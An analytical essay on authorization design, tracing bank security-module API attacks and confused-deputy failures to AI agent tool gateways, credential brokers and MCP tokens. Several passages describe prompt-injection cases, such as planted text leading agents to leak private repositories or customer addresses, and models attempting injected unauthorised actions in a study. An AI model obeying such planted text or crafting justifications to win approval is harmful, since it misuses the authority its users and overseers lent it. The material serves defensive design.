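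Even more seriously, a caller who controlled the position of the secret could recover a whole key one byte at a time. If the key started at the last byte of a block, that block contained only the key's first byte and text the caller already knew. The caller could have all 256 possible versions of the block encrypted and see which one matched. Repeating this for each byte would recover an eight-byte key in about 2,000 requests, although there are 72 quadrillion possible DES keys. The reserved key type didn't prevent this, because the caller used it only for the permitted command.

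Adida and colleagues based their argument on the manual and did not report testing a device. Recovering a key also required the module to accept a secret at any position, which the manual did not rule out, but the first result did not need this assumption. *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering* later described the flaw as present in every module that complied with the card industry's specification, because the industry had ordered the feature. The 2005 note proposes no repair, but its analysis suggests fixing the permitted message formats inside the module so that the caller cannot choose the secret's position or the text around it.

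### How the command sets grew

A bank was giving customers longer account numbers and wanted them to keep their PINs, so it asked Ross Anderson, who had designed a security module, for an extra command. The command took an old and a new account number and returned the adjustment to the stored PIN offset. Anderson supplied it and warned the bank to remove it after the conversion, but the bank left it in place. About a year and a half later, one of the bank's programmers realised that he could enter his own account number and the managing director's to get the difference between their PINs. He could then work out the director's PIN from his own, and he reported this to his boss.

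Most additions looked less dangerous than this one. The Visa module had about 60 commands by 2000. The 4758 had about 150, partly because IBM wanted it to do the work of IBM's earlier products and much of the Visa module's. Anderson and colleagues report that the Visa module's original designer considered it secure when he sold it and blamed its flaws on commands added later. He had a stake in the matter, but his recollection fits the 2005 case, in which two new commands defeated protections already in the module.

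The number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of commands. With 60 commands there are 3,600 ordered pairs, and with 150 there are 22,500. Ross Anderson asked how anyone could be sure that no chain of 17 commands would leak a key. With 150 commands there are about 10<sup>37</sup> such chains, not counting the choice of inputs. Most researchers checking cryptographic protocols at the time studied exchanges of three to five messages.

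Anderson was also uneasy about IBM's description of its command set as "comprehensive". A bank buys a security module because there are things the module should be unable to do, and each added command makes it harder to say what those things are.

Modules with few commands can also be insecure. Bond and Anderson extracted the master key from a Prism module in an experiment, although it had only about 25 commands. Any user could keep adding chosen shares to the master key, and after each addition the module returned a test value that helped an attacker search for the key. Bond concluded that complex modules should have been kept simpler, but that simple ones lacked distinctions they needed. For example, giving PIN keys their own type would have made the Visa module slightly more complicated but considerably safer.

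### Repairs to key entry

Several of these attacks depended on how staff loaded keys. The 4758 let a bank give one employee permission to load the first share of a key and others permission to add the rest. Because every later share used the same command, any one of those other employees could add several. Bond and Anderson pointed out that the first employee and one other could together load a key of their choice, however many people were supposed to take part. They recommended a separate command for each share, each with its own permission, so that the module could count the different people who had contributed.

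They also proposed combining the shares with a hash function instead of XOR, so that an employee who alters a share still changes the key but cannot control how. This does not work when a bank needs to divide an existing key, because nobody can calculate shares that hash to a given result. For that case they suggested decrypting the key under two of the shares in turn and using the result as the third share.

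IBM had suggested testing keys for errors when they arrived, but Bond and Anderson found this difficult to do securely. If the person who enters the last share also runs the test, that person can approve an altered key. If somebody else runs it, the last shareholder can prepare two keys, submit the correct one for testing and use the altered one in an attack. A test helps only if the module does not release a key until it passes. The Visa module worked this way, although its check value had only six digits.

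Bond and Anderson considered a procedure used with some copies of the Visa module a model of good practice. Three officials stood around the machine while a security manager's key put it into a special mode. The machine then printed three shares of a new key, each with the same check value for the complete key. Staff took the shares to the other bank and entered them there, and the new key became active only if the result matched the check value. The procedure was slow, but Bond and Anderson warned that attempts to streamline it tended to be dangerous, because shares entered at different times are hard to tie together.

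The manufacturers fixed many of the published flaws. In 2020, Ross Anderson wrote that IBM's current module had changed little from the 4758 apart from such fixes, and *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering* reports that the latest modules enforce stricter key types. But older ways of managing keys and PINs survive because hundreds of vendors and thousands of banks would have to change them together. Stricter key types also do not prevent some later attacks, which used error messages or yes-or-no answers to work out PINs.

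### How far the comparison with agent gateways holds

Security modules and tool gateways both face callers that can send any permitted request, in any order, and keep the answers. According to *Analysis of Security APIs FAQ*, the interface should protect critical data whether the calling program is malicious or merely faulty. The bank's programmer would have had to study a manual and plan the sequence of requests, but a persistent agent can also stumble on such a sequence while trying to finish its task.

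Some of the causes apply directly to gateways. A gateway that treats all text alike has too few types, so it cannot distinguish another customer's address from a note the agent is allowed to send. Similarly, the agent in Hossain and colleagues' example could send an auditor raw invoice rows because the tool accepted any file. Gateways also grow as companies connect more tools. Adding one tool to a gateway with 30 creates 61 new ordered pairs of tools, which a review of the new tool alone will not cover. The problems with XOR apply less well, since few business tools do arithmetic on secrets. However, the damage from the bank's PIN adjustment command came from ordinary subtraction.

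The largest difference is that a module's commands have exact meanings. An equation describes each command, and the result depends only on the inputs and the stored keys. This let Bond and Anderson show on paper that two equal shares give zero, and it let Adida and colleagues find flaws by reading a manual. The policy is equally exact, because the caller either can or can't obtain the PIN. A refund tool comes close to this exactness, since its requests consist of order numbers and amounts. But the effect of a tool that sends email depends on what the message says, who reads it and what they do next, so a similar study of its manual could miss harmful sequences of requests that depend on those things.

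In other respects a gateway is easier to defend. Bond noted that modules that store their encrypted keys elsewhere cannot reliably delete them, because a caller can keep a copy and submit it again later. A gateway on an ordinary server can record every request and keep a total for each order. The damage is also often easier to see and limit. An excessive refund appears in the payment provider's records, whereas a programmer who has obtained an encrypted PIN key can decrypt it on a private computer. If criminals get the PIN key, the bank has to reissue its customers' cards and PINs.

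Anderson and colleagues describe a choice that designers of both security modules and tool gateways face. If a module lets the bank's computer call any cryptographic function, the keys are in effect "at the disposal of the server", even if they never leave the module. If the commands are instead specific to the application, the module has to compute with secrets while a possibly hostile caller supplies many of the inputs, and they knew of no general way to make that safe. For the online shop, the choice is between a tool that sends any request to the payment provider and one that only refunds a given order. The narrow tool is easier to check against the shop's policy, but the shop will need more of these tools as the agent's work expands and will have to check how they combine.

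## Confused deputies and whose authority a program uses

Some guards fail because they use their own authority to carry out a request when they should have checked whether the requester's authority allowed it. Computer scientists call a program that does this a confused deputy, after an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

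Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with inessential details changed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler was in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could give it the name of a file in which to write optional debugging output.

Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff changed the compiler to record this in a statistics file in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license" so it could write to files in its own directory.

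SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. Because the compiler's license covered SYSX, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

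The customer who ran the compiler lent it the authority to write to that customer's files, and the license let it write in SYSX. The compiler needed the license only for the statistics, but the license applied to every file it opened. This is ambient authority, which applies to a program's requests without being named in them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller et al., 2003) describes the alternative, in which a program must select the authority it uses for each access, and argues that a system without this property cannot prevent confused deputies.

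In Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Karp gives a definition that he finds most people understand: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He adds that people who work on AI agent safety often mistake the problem for a bug in the deputy's code.

### Why the patches failed

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler. It could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another was added.

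A narrower license would have helped only in part. If the compiler could write to nothing in SYSX except the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have ruined the statistics by naming that file. Because a narrower license limits the damage, Karp's claim that least privilege has nothing to do with confused deputies seems too strong, but the compiler could still use its own authority to write to a file the customer named.

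The code that saved the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong, without being edited, when the staff gave the compiler its license. To foresee the problem, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's general rules for opening files didn't work well. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access made some secure program insecure, and each restriction broke a legitimate program. The last time Hardy wrote these rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

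Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose between its license and the customer's authority before opening a file. If the compiler chose the customer's authority for debugging output, the operating system would refuse to open BILL. But some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the system also had forms of authority that did not concern files. Hardy concluded that a program should receive a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. Hardy had an interest in that conclusion, because he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system used capabilities throughout, but the failures of the patches are persuasive regardless.

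### Access lists and three parties

An access control list (ACL) records who may do what to a resource. Tyler Close argued in *ACLs don't* that such lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties take part, because messages between the parties lose information that the decision requires. The argument has four steps:

1. An access list decides according to who sent a request and which resource it names.
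2. A program that deals with several parties sends requests containing names that other parties supplied.
3. The request does not record who supplied the name or whose authority the sender meant to use.
4. Two requests can therefore be identical even though one should succeed and the other should fail, and the list must allow both or refuse both.

Close (2009) gave an example on a mailing list for web standards. A photo site and a printing site keep their files with the same storage company. To print a picture, the photo site asks the printing site to open a job. The printing site creates an empty file at the storage company, lets the photo site write to it and replies with the file's address. The photo site then asks the storage company to copy the picture to that address.

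Suppose the printing site replies with the address of another of the user's photos. The photo site sends its usual copy request, and the storage company overwrites the second photo with the first. The storage company correctly checked that the photo site was allowed to write to that file, but the address was chosen by the printing site, which had no right to change the photo.

Ian Hickson, then the editor of the HTML standard, replied that the photo site had trusted hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made, since both addresses were at the same company and the photo site was allowed to write to both. The photo site could refuse to overwrite any of its own pictures, which would work here. But this resembles refusing to write in SYSX, and it would fail if a user really wanted to replace a picture. The example shows that the storage company's list lacks the information for a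 correct decision, though the photo site's programmers might be able to supply it.

Close traced a common attack on websites, cross-site request forgery, to the same error. In this attack, a page from one site makes the user's browser send a request to another site. The browser automatically attaches the user's login details for the second site, which then treats the request as the user's own.

### Passing the requester's identity along

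One reply to Close is to put the missing information into the request. *Calculus for Access Control*, an earlier paper, gives a logic for requests that a party makes on its own behalf or on someone else's, and a language for access lists. In Hardy's case, the operating system would refuse a request from "the compiler on behalf of this customer" to write to BILL, but would still let the compiler write the statistics on its own behalf.

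This answers the third step of Close's argument if every request carries the right identities. But the compiler's programmers must attach the customer's identity to the debugging output and omit it from the statistics, which is like the "switch hats" call with more identities to manage. If they forget to attach it to a request, the compiler's ambient authority applies. Judging every request by the rights of the person who started the job would not work either. As Karp points out, the code that updates a log acts for the compiler, and the customer may have no right to write to that log. Policy or law may also prevent the deputy from learning what the requester is allowed to do, and Karp cites the American health privacy law HIPAA as an example.

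Java and Microsoft's .NET were designed to do part of this automatically. Before a sensitive action, they inspect the call stack, which lists the routines that have started but not finished, and check that all of them have permission. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007), in *Beyond stack inspection*, note that a routine that has already finished can still influence the action, for example by having supplied the file name. The check misses that routine because it is no longer on the stack. Browsers have even less information to check. In a message that van Kesteren (2009) quotes, Close observes that a browser distinguishes only the sites that pages come from, so it treats small programs by different authors on one page as a single party.

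A more thorough method is to track where each value came from. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from these attacks. Using a small model language, they proved that such tracking can guarantee that a program meets the definition. Tracking only the values themselves is enough for some programs. For the rest, the system must also track indirect influence, as when a requester's input determines which of two files a program writes to without naming either. They also proved that capabilities alone do not stop every such attack.

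A different approach is to stop attaching authority automatically. In 2009 Close supported a proposal for browsers to send requests between sites without the user's login details, saying it would eliminate an entire class of attacks. Sicking (2009) doubted that it would eliminate them, because programmers often send all their requests through a shared library and could make it add a security token to each one. If a site then used the library with an address from a third party, the problem would return. Sicking agreed that the proposal would make this less likely. The same concern applies to an AI agent's gateway if it attaches a company's key to requests for whatever address the agent supplies.

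### Cloud services with many customers

AWS has a remedy for one kind of confused deputy. Suppose the online shop hires a monitoring company to look for faults in its AWS account. The shop creates a role, which is a set of permissions that another account may take on, and gives the company the role's name. The company monitors hundreds of customers this way, and it always makes its requests to AWS from its own account.

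A rival of the shop then signs up with the monitoring company and enters the name of the shop's role as its own. The monitoring software requests that role from AWS, which grants the request because the monitoring company is allowed to use the role. The rival can now read reports about the shop's systems. The monitoring company is the deputy, and it has used the permission the shop gave it on the rival's behalf.

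The remedy is an external ID, a value sent with the request. The monitoring company assigns a different ID to each customer, and the shop sets its role to require the ID it was assigned. When the rival enters the shop's role, the monitoring software sends the rival's external ID and AWS refuses the request. John Kemp describes the external ID as a secret that the two accounts share, in the mailing-list thread *Relevant to the recent thread* (2025). But secrecy matters less than who chooses the value. The monitoring software has to take it from its own records, because a rival who could enter both the role and the external ID would only need to learn the shop's value.

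An external ID passes the requester's identity along, but it works only if the shop sets its role to require one. Karp traces the problem to how cloud services delegate authority. The monitoring company can act for the shop only by impersonating it, which means taking on the shop's role.

### Two deputies in an agent system

An agent can be a deputy for whoever wrote the text it reads, and a gateway can be a deputy for the agent. Suppose a dishonest customer sends a shop a complaint and attaches a file containing an instruction to look up another customer's order and include the address in the reply. If the agent complies, it uses its access to orders on behalf of the file's author. If the gateway then uses the shop's access to all orders to fetch that one, without checking which customer the agent is serving, it is a confused deputy as well.

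The shop can repair the gateway without repairing the agent by tying each conversation to one customer. The gateway then refuses requests for anyone else's order, even when someone has misled the agent. But suppose the agent checks a courier's web page, and text planted there leads it to ask to cancel the order of the customer it is serving. The request concerns the right customer and a permitted action, so the gateway forwards it. Karp (2025) describes this limit in general terms, noting that the component that checks permissions receives a legitimate request from one party and cannot detect that another party prompted it.

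### The salary database

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for the case in which the agent's own user asks for too much. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that party *a* may access resource *b*. An agent that accesses a target at a user's request is a confused deputy if

(*user*, *target*) ∉ *R* and (*agent*, *target*) ∈ *R*.

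In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee isn't allowed to access the human resources database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. Both parts of the condition hold, so an agent that runs the query is a confused deputy. If the head of human resources makes the same request, the first part fails and the agent may answer. If neither the employee nor the agent has access, the second part fails and the database refuses the query without a special check.

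To apply the condition, the guard has to check the user's permission as well as the agent's. It also has to define the target narrowly enough. An employee may be entitled to see only one salary in the database, so a rule that treats the whole database as a single target would either block a request for that salary or allow access to the others too.

The condition doesn't cover planted text, because the user may have every right to the resource that the text's author wants. Siu and colleagues call this case indirect prompt injection and define it instead as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's task. They require both because agents often have to follow outsiders' instructions. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, for example, the recipe's oven temperature is a legitimate instruction even though its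 source is unauthenticated, because following it serves the user's task.

This definition has trouble with another of their examples, in which a user asks an agent to order ingredients and the recipe page tells it to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, even though paying serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. But their overall formula for a secure action accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would not count the choice of card as a violation of this kind. Whether an action helps with a task is evidently a separate question from who had the authority to request it.

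Either definition is even harder to apply in practice. To recognise planted instructions, a guard needs to know which of the agent's inputs caused an action. Rajani and colleagues could track this in their small language because its rules specify how each value arises. Siu and colleagues regard doing the same for a language model as an open problem. Current defences use rougher checks, and Siu and colleagues cite results for two of them from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. A detector that looks for planted instructions cut successful attacks by 86%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 69% to 41.5%. A filter that limits which tools the agent can use cut attacks by 88%.

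### What is new when the deputy is a language model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies three differences between agents and Hardy's compiler. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and involve chance. Authority passes through a chain of people, companies, agents and services. And the hostile request arrives as text inside a document, an email or a tool's reply, whereas the compiler received an explicit command.

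Their example combines all three. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, where one message requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance agent calls a payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can confirm which program called it, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email led to the payment.

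The most important difference seems to be chance. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, so its programmers could have tested a repair and relied on the result. A planted instruction may fail to affect a model 97 times out of 100, but Surapani and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep trying. The other two differences have closer precedents. Close's photo site was already part of a chain of parties that didn't trust one another, and cross-site request forgery already hid requests inside web pages. But a browser follows fixed rules about which parts of a page send requests, while any sentence an agent reads might influence what it does next.

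Longer chains also make it harder to pass the requester's identity along. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Common access tokens don't solve this, because a token that permits sending email usually doesn't specify the task or the recipient. Siu and colleagues' framework covers one agent acting for one user, and they acknowledge that it does not specify how authority should pass between agents.

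Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent lose its standing permission to make changes once it has read untrusted text, and that a separate check authorise each change after that. This would have stopped the invoice payment. Having a person do the check would be expensive for the online shop, because every complaint is untrusted text and an employee would have to approve every refund. An automatic check would cost less, but it would again have to determine whether the shop wanted the refund.

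### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP tool server often has to call another service, such as a payment provider, to carry out an agent's request. The simplest way is to forward the access token that arrived with the request, but the June 2025 version of the MCP specification forbids this. A server must accept only tokens meant for that server and use a separate token when it calls another service.

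The reason is that the second service could misidentify whose request it has received. It might accept a forwarded token as if it belonged to the tool server, or treat it as already checked by the tool server. Its logs could then name the wrong party, and limits that the tool server should have applied might never take effect.

The rule prevents this confusion, but the tool server still has to decide which requests to allow. If the server calls the payment provider with its own token, the provider checks the server's authority, which may be much greater than the agent's. The server is then in the same position as Hardy's compiler, and it has to check each request against what the agent and its user may do. Surapani and colleagues mention a standard for exchanging tokens that lets a service act on a user's behalf. This can carry the user's identity further along the chain, but someone still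 has to write the rule that uses that identity.

### Oracles without a confused deputy

A confused deputy uses the wrong party's authority, but a guard can be an oracle without making that mistake. Using the requester's authority would have saved Tymshare's billing records and protected the salaries. It would not stop the three refunds to the customer owed $240, because the gateway already applies the agent's own limit to each refund. A complete record of who prompted each request would not stop them either.

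## What credential brokers prevent and what they still allow

A credential broker keeps the payment provider's key away from the shop's agent, so the agent can't steal it and bypass the gateway. But the agent can still get the broker to use the key on its behalf, so the broker can still be an oracle.

### How Managed Agents keeps tokens out of the sandbox

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) explains how the company adopted brokering in its hosted service for running agents. At first, the service kept credentials in the same container as the model's code, which exposed them to prompt injection. An attacker who obtained the credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

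One obvious response is to limit what each token can do. Anthropic objects that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that the assumption becomes less safe as models improve. A different assumption in its harness had already become outdated. The harness included a workaround for a model that finished tasks too early when it ran short of context, which became useless when a later model stopped doing this.

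Anthropic therefore moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox cannot reach them, using two methods. The first is for Git, the program that most developers use to share versions of their code. While setting up the sandbox, the service uses the repository's token to copy the files and configure the connection back to the original repository. The agent can then fetch and send changes with ordinary Git commands without handling the token. Anthropic does not explain how Git can use the token from inside the sandbox while other code there cannot read it.

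For other tools, the company uses a vault and a proxy:

1. Anthropic stores the access token for an external service in a vault outside the sandbox.
2. When the model requests a tool, the request goes to the proxy with a different token, which identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credentials in the vault.
4. The proxy calls the external service with those credentials.

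The harness never receives the credentials either. The payment provider would reject the session token, but anyone who holds it can ask the proxy to use any of that session's credentials.

Anthropic's objection to limited tokens therefore applies to the proxy as well. The shop still has to decide which requests the proxy will forward, and if it allows refunds of up to $100, it is assuming that the agent can't do much harm with refunds of that size. Moving the token protects the shop if models get better at finding secrets, but a model that gets better at combining permitted requests could still do harm. Limited tokens are still useful because they restrict what a harmful request can do if the proxy forwards it.

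### Theft and use

The case for a broker is a short argument:

1. An agent can copy a secret only if it can read the secret or work it out from something it reads.
2. The broker keeps the provider's key where the agent cannot read it, and the broker's answers do not reveal it.
3. So the agent cannot copy the key.
4. The provider acts only on requests that carry the key, and the agent can get the key used only through the broker.
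5. So every effect the agent has on the provider goes through the broker.

The argument is valid, but an owner has to check its premises. The banks' security modules stored their keys safely, but their responses still revealed the keys. The agent could also use an old refund tool with its own copy of the key to bypass the broker.

Most of the credentials that agents use are "bearer" credentials. Posta (2026) explains in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that these work for anyone who holds them. A copied key works from any computer, even after the task has ended, and the shop's gateway has no record of its use. Posta adds that an agent can leak a key without any attacker, for example by including it in a request for help from another program. If the premises hold, a broker lets the shop log every use of the key and end the agent's access at once.

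The argument doesn't rule out the agent doing harm through the broker. To rule that out, the shop would also need to know that every sequence of requests the broker permits is harmless, which doesn't depend on where the broker stores the key. For example, an agent doesn't need to see the key to send three refunds of up to $100 on one order.

Theft is still a serious problem, because many companies leave secrets where agents can read them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, including a token for code repositories. On two of the nine machines, any local program could read the file that held the agent's credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used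 OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account.

### Harm without theft

Maiti's remedy is a second container that runs beside each agent and holds all the agent's keys. The agent sends its request to this container, which adds the right key, forwards the request and returns the response. Maiti writes that an attacker who takes over the agent gains "access to the proxy interface, not the raw credentials".

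That interface still answers requests. The proxy limits how often the agent sends them, where they go and how large they are, regardless of their purpose. A query for one patient's record could satisfy all these limits whether or not the agent had a good reason to see the record.

Maiti presents the proxy as eliminating the kind of exposure that the audit found. This is plausible, and the audit is evidence of the problem, but the 90 days of results don't test the proxy. During that period, the company's hardened machines still kept credentials in files, though with tighter permissions, and the company was still moving to the new system that included the proxy.

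An incident that Ganesan reviews shows why hiding an agent's token is not enough. In 2025, a malicious message in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. The attack did not require stealing the token, so a broker that held it and forwarded the same requests would not have prevented the leak. The broker would have needed a rule limiting which repositories the agent could read or where it could publish.

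Ganesan's own design includes such a rule. A separate program keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware, and a person signs a "mandate" that lists the services and actions the agent may use and when its access ends. A person must also approve each request for an action the mandate marks as high-risk. The software that runs the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, and the model cannot change it, so planted text can't lead the agent to use its payment key at an impostor's site.

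Ganesan acknowledges that someone who controls the text an agent reads can still make it request actions and misuse services that the mandate permits. Of five past incidents he assesses, he expects the design to block three, including two in which malicious software stole credentials from developers' machines. He rates the repository leak only as "contained", because the agent could still misuse the repositories named in its mandate. These are predictions, since he has not yet built a full version. He also considers vaults and proxies a partial solution because the secrets inside them are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who breaks in and takes them.

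### Three ways to lend a credential

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares several kinds of broker. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expired on 30 September 2026, and Hartman does not appear to have published a later version.

Hartman divides the broker into two components. A policy component decides whether an agent may have access but never handles credentials. A delivery component can use the vault but acts only on signed approvals from the policy component. The draft then describes three models for giving an agent access.

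| Model | What the agent receives | What the broker can inspect | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxy | No credential, because the broker adds it to each request | Every request and response | It adds delay, its failure stops the work, and it must understand each service's format. |
| B: short-lived token | A narrow token that expires within seconds or minutes | The request for the token | The agent holds a usable credential, and the service must support such tokens. |
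| C: temporary loan | The real long-lived credential, which the broker later revokes | The request for the credential | If revocation fails, the agent keeps its access. |

Hartman says the proxy provides the strongest isolation but recommends short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them, mostly for practical reasons. Every request through a proxy makes two trips across the network, and at large scale the proxy can become a bottleneck. In Model B, the broker only issues tokens, and the agent then calls the service directly. The large cloud providers already issue many such tokens. Hartman discourages Model C except for old services that offer no alternative.

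The draft also makes stolen short-lived tokens harder to use. The agent generates a public key and a matching private key, and the broker ties the token to the public key. The agent then signs each request with the private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. However, the token and the private key are both in the agent's memory, and Hartman notes that a thief who copies both defeats the protection.

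Posta thinks Hartman has the order backwards and that most companies should use the proxy first. Tying a token to a key works only if the service checks the signature on every request, and Posta says most services don't, including GitHub for its personal access tokens. Without that check, anyone who obtains a short-lived token can use it until it expires. Posta works on a commercial gateway that uses the proxy model and so has an interest in this conclusion. But Hartman also sends requests through a proxy when a service can't check signatures. If such services are as common as Posta says, much of the traffic would go through a proxy under Hartman's approach too.

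The proxy has another advantage when the concern is misuse rather than theft, because it can compare every refund with the $100 limit and keep a total for each order. In Model B, the broker receives only the request for a token. If the token lasts 60 seconds and the agent sends a refund every two seconds, one approval leads to 30 refunds that don't pass through the broker. Hartman lists another weakness of this model, which is that a token's limits depend on what the service's own system can express. If the provider doesn't offer a token limited to a total of $100 on a given order, the broker can't enforce the shop's policy through the token.

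Model B also partly conflicts with the draft's advice on preventing agents from bypassing the broker. Hartman suggests network rules that block direct contact between agents and the services the broker covers. These rules suit a proxy, but Model B requires direct contact. He also suggests a filter that lets a request out only if it carries a valid token from the broker, which would work with short-lived tokens.

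### When the agent can ask again

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* illustrates the benefit of Model B with an agent that uses four services. It reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong and sends a message to the staff on duty. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials at once. With a broker, an attacker who takes over the agent during the first step finds a single read-only token that expires in under a minute. Hartman concludes that the attacker can't move on to the other services because their credentials don't exist yet.

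This is true of an attacker who copies the token and leaves. But prompt injection steers the agent itself, which can still ask the broker for the next credential under its own identity. Querying the database and messaging staff are part of the agent's usual work, so the broker might well approve those requests automatically. Hartman's draft describes a version of this threat, in which a compromised agent shapes its requests to qualify for automatic approval. It also warns that several agents could combine access that looks harmless separately, and recommends comparing their activity.

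The draft's alarms have a similar limit. The broker stores fake credentials that no legitimate job needs, and any attempt to use one triggers an alert and ends the session. This can catch an intruder searching for secrets, but not an agent that misuses only its permitted requests, because that agent never tries to use a fake credential.

### Why the agent's reasons don't count

Each request to Hartman's broker identifies the agent, the service, the action and how long the agent needs access. It also includes a justification, such as "Post weekly standup summary". The draft forbids the policy component from using this text in its decision, which depends instead on the agent's identity, the policy for the requested action, the agent's past behaviour and the level of approval the risk requires. The broker keeps the justification so that investigators can read it after an incident.

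This rule exists because a compromised agent can write whatever justification is most likely to win approval. The agent also chooses the action and the duration, but those choices limit the token it gets, so a request for 60 seconds of read-only access yields a token that allows only that. The justification doesn't limit the token, because a token for posting to a channel can be used to post either a summary or stolen data.

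The rule also makes the broker ignore honest explanations, such as an agent's true statement that a customer's kettle arrived cracked. This loses little information, because a dishonest or misled agent could send the same sentence. The shop could use better evidence, such as a delivery record that the agent can't edit.

Hartman's claim that no risk remains from misleading justifications if developers follow the specification seems too strong, because the rule covers only the automatic decision. When a request is moderately risky, the broker notifies a person, who sees the justification along with the agent's identity and the requested action. A persuasive justification could therefore still win approval. The request also refers to the user's original instruction, and showing the approver that instruction instead of the justification would give the agent less influence.

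Approvers must use a physical security key or similar device for high-risk requests. This helps confirm who approved the request but not whether they considered it carefully. To test approvers' attention, the draft recommends occasionally showing them harmless requests that look suspicious. Hartman accepts that technical measures can't fully stop people from approving requests out of habit.

### Tools checked, values unchecked

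A request can come from the right agent, use a permitted tool and still name the wrong bank account. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether popular agent software checks for this. "Capability" in the title means access to a tool, not the unforgeable references Hardy recommended.

The June 2026 audit covered the public source code of three products. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. In each, Mellafe Zuvic looked for a fixed rule that checks the actual values in a model's request against a policy before the tool runs and refuses the request unless the policy allows it.

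All three products restrict which tools an agent can use, but none of them includes such a check by default:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** find the tool by name, usually check that the input has the right form, and run it. Programmers can add a step for human approval, but the frameworks do not require one.
- **LlamaIndex** confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's values. It has a description of the form those values should take, but no rule about which values are acceptable.
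- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit** lets a merchant restrict the available operations and the permissions of the key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment that the model supplied.

Checking a value's format does not solve the problem, because a thief's account number has the same format as the merchant's. The audit does not show that any particular company is vulnerable, since companies can add their own checks. It also did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may check requests after the toolkit sends them.

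### How often models attempt unauthorised actions

The missing check matters more if models often make unauthorised requests. Mellafe Zuvic reports results from a companion test of 27 models, run in a sandbox that prevented real harm. Planted text asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

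The averages combine models with very different rates. Two of the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, attempted the action every time. The flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but some other flagships had high rates.

The wording of the planted text also had a large effect. In separate tests, mistral-large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when given a crude instruction, and in 45.9% when the text presented the action as part of the task. For glm-4.7, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. A company that tests its agent only against crude instructions could badly underestimate the risk. For Latam-GPT in Spanish, however, the rate fell from 24% to 4%. Mellafe Zuvic cautions that the drop may have more to do with how the test ran the model than with real resistance.

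These figures count attempts, which a guard could still have refused. They do not estimate how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary work, because every trial contained an attack. The separate wording tests used one author's collection of texts, one way of delivering them and single exchanges. The two averages have no confidence intervals. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by their cost and suitability for heavy use, without knowing which ones companies deploy. Still, the difference between the groups is a practical concern, because a shop that handles thousands of complaints has a reason to choose a cheaper model.

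### A check on values

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that examines each request between the model and the tool. It asks four questions:

1. Does the policy list this tool?
2. Are restricted values, such as the destination account, on an approved list?
3. If the request moves money, is the amount an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling?
4. If the action could cause harm when repeated, has the surrounding system supplied a trusted identifier for it, so that the service can recognise a duplicate?

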